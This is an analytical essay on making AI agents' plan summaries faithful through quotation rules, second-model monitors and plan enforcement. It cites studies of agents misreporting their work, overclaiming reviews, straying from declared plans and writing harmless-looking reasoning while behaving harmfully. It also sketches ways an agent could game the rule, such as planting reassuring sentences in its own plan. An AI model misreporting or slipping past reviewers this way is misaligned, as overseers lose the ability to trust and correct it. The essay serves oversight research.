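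Plans need a stricter rule. On many computers "Backup" and "backup" are different folders, so even ignoring capitalization could hide an error. Accepting any ellipsis would be worse, because "do … delete the old backups" would match a plan that reads "do not delete the old backups". A quotation can also mislead by stopping early, for example by including "delete the old backups" but omitting a condition that follows. The rule should probably require whole sentences or numbered steps.

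Some tools give a score instead of a yes or no. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) measures how much of a text comes verbatim from a trusted collection by calculating the share of its 25-character runs that also occur there. This measure would be too loose for plans. If a 200-character quotation is missing a "not" from the middle, about 23 of its 176 runs don't match, but it still scores 87%.

Software can also prevent misquotation. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a question-answering model that marks where each quotation begins and ends. The software doesn't restrict the rest of the answer, but inside a quotation it blocks any word that would stop the text from matching an unbroken passage in the supplied documents.

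Most recent models copy accurately without this constraint. Zhang and colleagues found that all 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched the cited section, 99.5% of them character for character. Ten of the 14 models had match rates of at least 97%, while the three weakest, all small models, ranged from 66% to 79%. The rule would therefore seldom require a strong model to retry.

### One plan, three variants

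Suppose a long plan contains these two steps:

- Step 4: "Copy the customer table to the staging server, then delete the old backups after the copy has been checked."
- Step 19: "If the check fails, proceed with the deletion after 24 hours."

Anyone who reads both knows that a failed check delays the deletion but doesn't prevent it.

The strictest variant allows only quotations. A summary that quotes Step 4 in full passes the text match, but a reviewer will probably conclude from it that the backups are safe if the check fails. Quoting Step 19 as well would correct that conclusion, but quoting it alone would leave the reviewer to guess what "the deletion" refers to.

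A looser variant allows short linking words between quotations. The summarizer might write that the agent will "copy the customer table to the staging server" and will only "delete the old backups after the copy has been checked". Both quotations are exact, but "only" makes the sentence false. A summarizer could add that word just to make the sentence read better. The software can limit the number of linking words or restrict them to a fixed list, but it can't check their meaning.

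The third variant allows paraphrase if each claim comes with a quotation. The summarizer might write "The old backups stay in place until the copy passes its check" and attach Step 4. The quotation matches because Step 4 is in the plan. A careful reader may notice that "checked" doesn't mean "passed", but will learn nothing about Step 19. The same variant also permits the clearest summary, "The agent will delete the old backups even if the check fails, though it will then wait 24 hours", with Steps 4 and 19 attached.

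| Variant | What the software guarantees | What can still mislead the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations only | Every word comes from the plan | The choice of passages, and how they read side by side |
| Quotations and linking words | Every quoted word comes from the plan | The choice of passages, and the linking words |
| Paraphrase with quotations | Every claim comes with a real passage | The choice of passages, and any claim that the passage doesn't support |

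*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* sets a higher standard, which a string match can't test, because a sentence must follow from its quotations as interpreted in their original context. The misleading summaries would fail because, in the context of the whole plan, Step 4 doesn't mean that a failed check protects the backups.

### Exact quotations that don't support the claim

Zhang and colleagues in effect tested the paraphrase variant, though on medical answers. They used 222 questions that a model had written from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model had to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked the quotations, and a language model then judged whether they supported every point of the claim. When they supported only part of it, the judge searched the guideline sections that the answering model had read for the missing evidence. These are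 the results for six of the 14 models:

| Model | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims that the quotations fully support | Fully supported after a search of the sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

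For 61% of its claims, Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation that didn't fully support the claim. In most of these cases, the claim added something the quotation didn't cover. One answer recommended counseling a patient about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quotation didn't give the starting time. The judge found support for most such additions in the text the model had read, so the quotation was usually just too short. Even so, a reader relying on the quotation couldn't have fully confirmed the claim.

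A less common error was strengthening a recommendation, for example from "should" to "must". Treating "checked" as "passed" is a similar mistake. Most models did better when told to make their quotations support every point, but a gap remained.

The support figures depend on a language model's verdicts. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing those verdicts and agreed with the model about as often as with each other. The questions were also easy in one respect, because the guidelines were sure to contain the answers. Still, the results show that a string match alone would be a weak safeguard for paraphrased summaries. It would accept almost all of Claude Opus 5's claims, but someone comparing the claims with the quotations would find that most were not fully supported.

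### The case for the rule

The main argument for a quotation rule is that agents' free-form accounts of their own work are often wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them.

They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. In 71 of these, the agent had promised behavior that its code didn't deliver under some condition. One task required the same indexes on new, rebuilt and recovered database tables. The tests passed and the agent announced "All tasks complete". As with Step 19, its report left out an important exception, which was that the code stopped before restoring the indexes on any table that already had a certain kind of key.

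In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files and recorded which files they opened. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the agent's report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. The instructions did not encourage the agents to hide anything.

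Software could catch some of these errors if summaries had to quote the plan. For example, if an agent wrote that the staging server is isolated from production and the plan did not say so, a rule allowing only quotations would reject the sentence. If the rule also allowed paraphrases, the agent would have to attach a passage from the plan, and the reviewer could see that the passage was about something else.

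Quoting should also remove rewording errors, which became more common in the copying experiments as one model copied less. It should make each claim quicker to check, since readers took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one.

Exact quotation also makes clear what the reviewer approved, so someone can later compare the agent's actions with those words. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) contains a prompt for a similar check on finished work. The evaluator lists each of the agent's claims beside any recorded tool call that supports it and marks the claim as verified or fabricated.

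### Leaving out the step that matters

The rule's most serious weakness is that the summarizer can still leave out Step 19. Of the 622 misleading reports that Smyth and colleagues found, 213 didn't mention the gap but made no false claim of a complete review. For Grok-4.6, this was true of 54 out of 62. An exact-match check would not catch these omissions.

One remedy is to require the summary to quote in full every irreversible step, such as deleting data, sending a payment or publishing something. Software then needs a way to recognize those steps. A list of keywords could catch "delete" in Step 4 and "deletion" in Step 19, but it would miss "set retention to 0", which erases existing backups in some systems. If the agent labelled the irreversible steps itself, it could leave out a label as easily as a quotation.

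In a stricter version, the software would let the agent use a destructive tool only for a step that the reviewer had seen quoted. The agent would then gain nothing by leaving a deletion out of the summary. But the software would also have to enforce each step's conditions, or approval of Step 4 could permit a deletion even after a check had failed.

Another remedy is to show the surrounding text with each quotation. This should prevent many of the errors that Zhang, Wan and Bansal found in copied summaries, such as a pronoun separated from the person it refers to. It wouldn't help the reviewer here, because Step 19 is 15 steps away. The software could instead list every other passage that mentions the same things as the quotation. A search for "check" or "deletion" would find Step 19, though in a plan about databases, a search for "backup" might return dozens of passages. In the study by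 Irons and colleagues, a keyword search chose the paragraphs that helped readers catch wrong answers, which suggests even a crude program can be a useful second source of evidence.

### A second model as a check

A second model could also read the whole plan and look for what the summary gets wrong or leaves out. Yang and colleagues built a similar detector for work reports with GPT-6 Astra. It checks each claim in a report against the agent's records, guided by the types of error the team had found. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it caught only 60%. They left out claims whose truth they couldn't determine from the records, so the detector would probably do worse on a full set. It also checks only the claims a report makes, so it isn't designed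 to find omissions.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested something closer to finding omissions. They collected 100 coding sessions in which a user had later objected to one of the agent's decisions. In one illustration, the agent's cleanup would delete saved data that the user wanted to keep. A monitoring model saw each session's record up to the objection and had to identify the decision that needed the user's attention and cite the evidence.

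Eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions, and in 37% to 61% with a program that grouped related evidence. Without the program, three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of the records and 42% on the longest third.

These records averaged 54,000 tokens, far more than most plans, so a second model might do better with a plan. But it would probably still miss some important steps. Two monitors that each missed 39% would both miss only 15% if their errors were independent. In practice, they will often miss the same steps.

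### Space and expert language

Quoting also takes a lot of space. By the earlier estimate, a 250-word summary can quote only about 2% of a 10,000-word plan. If the plan had 12 irreversible steps, each 25 words long with its conditions, quoting them all would take 300 words. The length limit could exclude quotations, but then the reviewer would have more to read.

How much people will read is uncertain. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) suggests that agents produce documents to help people check their work, such as a short file on how a data pipeline handles missing values. It leaves open how much people can take in before their judgement suffers. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 mostly very experienced developers who use software agents. They wanted efficient oversight and didn't expect it to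 be perfect. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, so other reviewers may behave differently. But if even very experienced developers take shortcuts, a long list of quotations should at least begin with the irreversible steps.

Some reviewers won't understand the plan's own words. "Set retention to 0" is an accurate quotation, but someone who doesn't manage databases may not realize that it can erase the backups. *ReTrace* (2025) describes a tool that uses one language model to label and summarize another's reasoning, then displays the result as a diagram. In a user study, people understood the reasoning more accurately, and with less perceived effort, from the diagrams than from the raw text. That text was long and complex, so a few well-chosen quotations might be easier to understand than it was.

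The summary could put a plain explanation under any quotation that needs one. For example, it could quote "set retention to 0" and add "This erases all existing backups." The explanation may be wrong, and a string match can't check it because it isn't in the plan. But an expert could quickly check it against the quotation above it, and a reviewer without that knowledge would at least know what to ask about.

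### Consequences that the plan never states

Some of the most useful information isn't in the plan. If the copy is faulty and there are no newer backups, carrying out Steps 4 and 19 will leave the company without a good backup. Neither step mentions this risk, and the plan may not include whether newer backups exist. A summary restricted to quotations can't include the warning. Under a strict definition of faithfulness, a paraphrase that included it would contain unsupported content.

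The summary could put warnings in a separate section, freely worded and clearly labelled as interpretation. The quotation rule would then apply only to the description of the plan. A second model should probably write the warnings, since the agent may have overlooked the problems they describe.

Sun and colleagues built a tool that does part of this for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of its reviews looks for important choices that the plan or the user's request leaves open. In one case, a plan named accuracy and recall as measures of success without saying which came first. The tool flagged the omission, and the user chose accuracy. In tests on five tasks based on real problems, the tool raised the key issue every time, while Codex alone never did. Because the five cases were selected, they show that the tool can work but not how often it would.

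One benchmark suggests that models often fail to notice what a specification leaves out. It uses 100 software specifications with a total of 484 requirements deleted, and models must identify from the code what the specifications no longer cover. The best model scored 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### When the agent writes the text it quotes

Unlike the summarizers in the news and how-to experiments, which had nothing to gain from their errors, an agent might benefit from a summary that makes its plan look safe. If training rewards finished tasks, and the agent can't finish a task until someone approves its plan, training will favor summaries that win approval, even if the agent doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

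Unlike a news summarizer, the agent also writes the text it summarizes, so it can get around the quotation rule. It could open the plan with an overview that reads "This plan is fully reversible and keeps all customer data safe", and then quote that sentence in the summary. The quote would match the plan, but the reviewer would still be reading a free-form summary.

Software could prevent this by accepting quotations only from the steps the agent will carry out. The agent could still word those steps vaguely. If Step 19 read "After 24 hours, continue to the next stage whatever the result of the check", even a full and exact quotation might not alert the reviewer to the deletion. The vagueness could be accidental, as it sometimes is in instructions people write. Requiring each step to name the action and the data it affects would help, and software could reject a step that used a destructive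 tool without naming it.

Plans may also leave out what drives the agent. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) examines whether models admit that the reasoning they write before answering influences their answers. It also describes earlier research in which models whose training included monitoring of their reasoning wrote harmless-looking reasoning while behaving harmfully. If reviewers' decisions fed back into training, plans might become misleading in the same way, and a summary that quoted them exactly would be faithful to a misleading plan.

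Finally, the agent may not follow the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write a plan and then work through it one action at a time. They counted a plan as followed if the agent carried out every step they could score in the right order, even if it also took other actions.

Runs met this standard 12% to 25% of the time on software repairs, 22% to 27% on simulated household tasks, and 28% to 68% on two sets of web tasks. Runs with longer plans met it less often. On one set of web tasks, Qwen3.6-35B followed 62% of its shortest plans and 4% of those with more than ten steps. The standard is strict, and a run can fail it because the agent sensibly changed course. But someone who approved a plan from a summary would want to know about such changes.

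Other software can hold an agent to its plan. When Oota and colleagues used programs that sent the agent through its plan in a fixed structure, success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the software repairs, so enforcing the plan need not make the agent less capable. Oota and colleagues didn't check these runs for compliance, because they assumed the programs guaranteed the order of the steps. Some of the programs also let the agent revise the remaining steps. The reviewer's approval would then no longer cover everything the agent does, so the software would have to ask again before any new irreversible step.

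### How far the evidence carries over

No published experiment appears to have tested a quotation rule on summaries of agents' plans, so the evidence on how well one would work is indirect. The closest studies concern agents' reports on finished work, monitors that read agents' records, and quotations in answers to questions.

The findings about copying should carry over best to plan summaries, because a string match works the same way on a plan as on a clinical guideline, and a model that can copy one exactly can probably copy the other. Rewording errors should also occur, though perhaps less often, because an agent that has just written a plan is less likely to misunderstand it than a model reading a stranger's article. But having the right information doesn't guarantee an accurate report, since the agents that overstated their file reviews had records of which files they had opened.

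News is a poor model for plans in one important way. News writers put the main points first, so an extract from the opening of an article often covers them, but the opening of a plan is unlikely to include exceptions like Step 19. How-to articles are closer in form because they also consist of instructions, and faithfulness rose with copying there too. But each source in that experiment was a single paragraph, with no later steps to change the meaning of earlier ones.

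Answering a question is also easier than summarizing a plan in one respect, because the question tells the model what is relevant. A person approving a plan may not know what to ask. A reviewer could get some of this advantage by asking the model the same questions about every plan, such as "What will the agent delete, and what could stop it?", and requiring quotations in the answers. A correct answer to the second half of that question must include Step 19, so omitting it would be a clear error rather than a defensible choice about what to include.

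The biggest difference is motive. Among the experiments with human readers, only those that assigned advisers to argue for a wrong answer show what happens when someone selects quotations to mislead. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human advisers arguing for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Those advisers were trying hard to win, and nobody knows how often training would push an agent to do the same. For an agent that benefits from approval, the rate of accidental errors in document summaries is probably closer to a minimum for its error rate than to a forecast of it.
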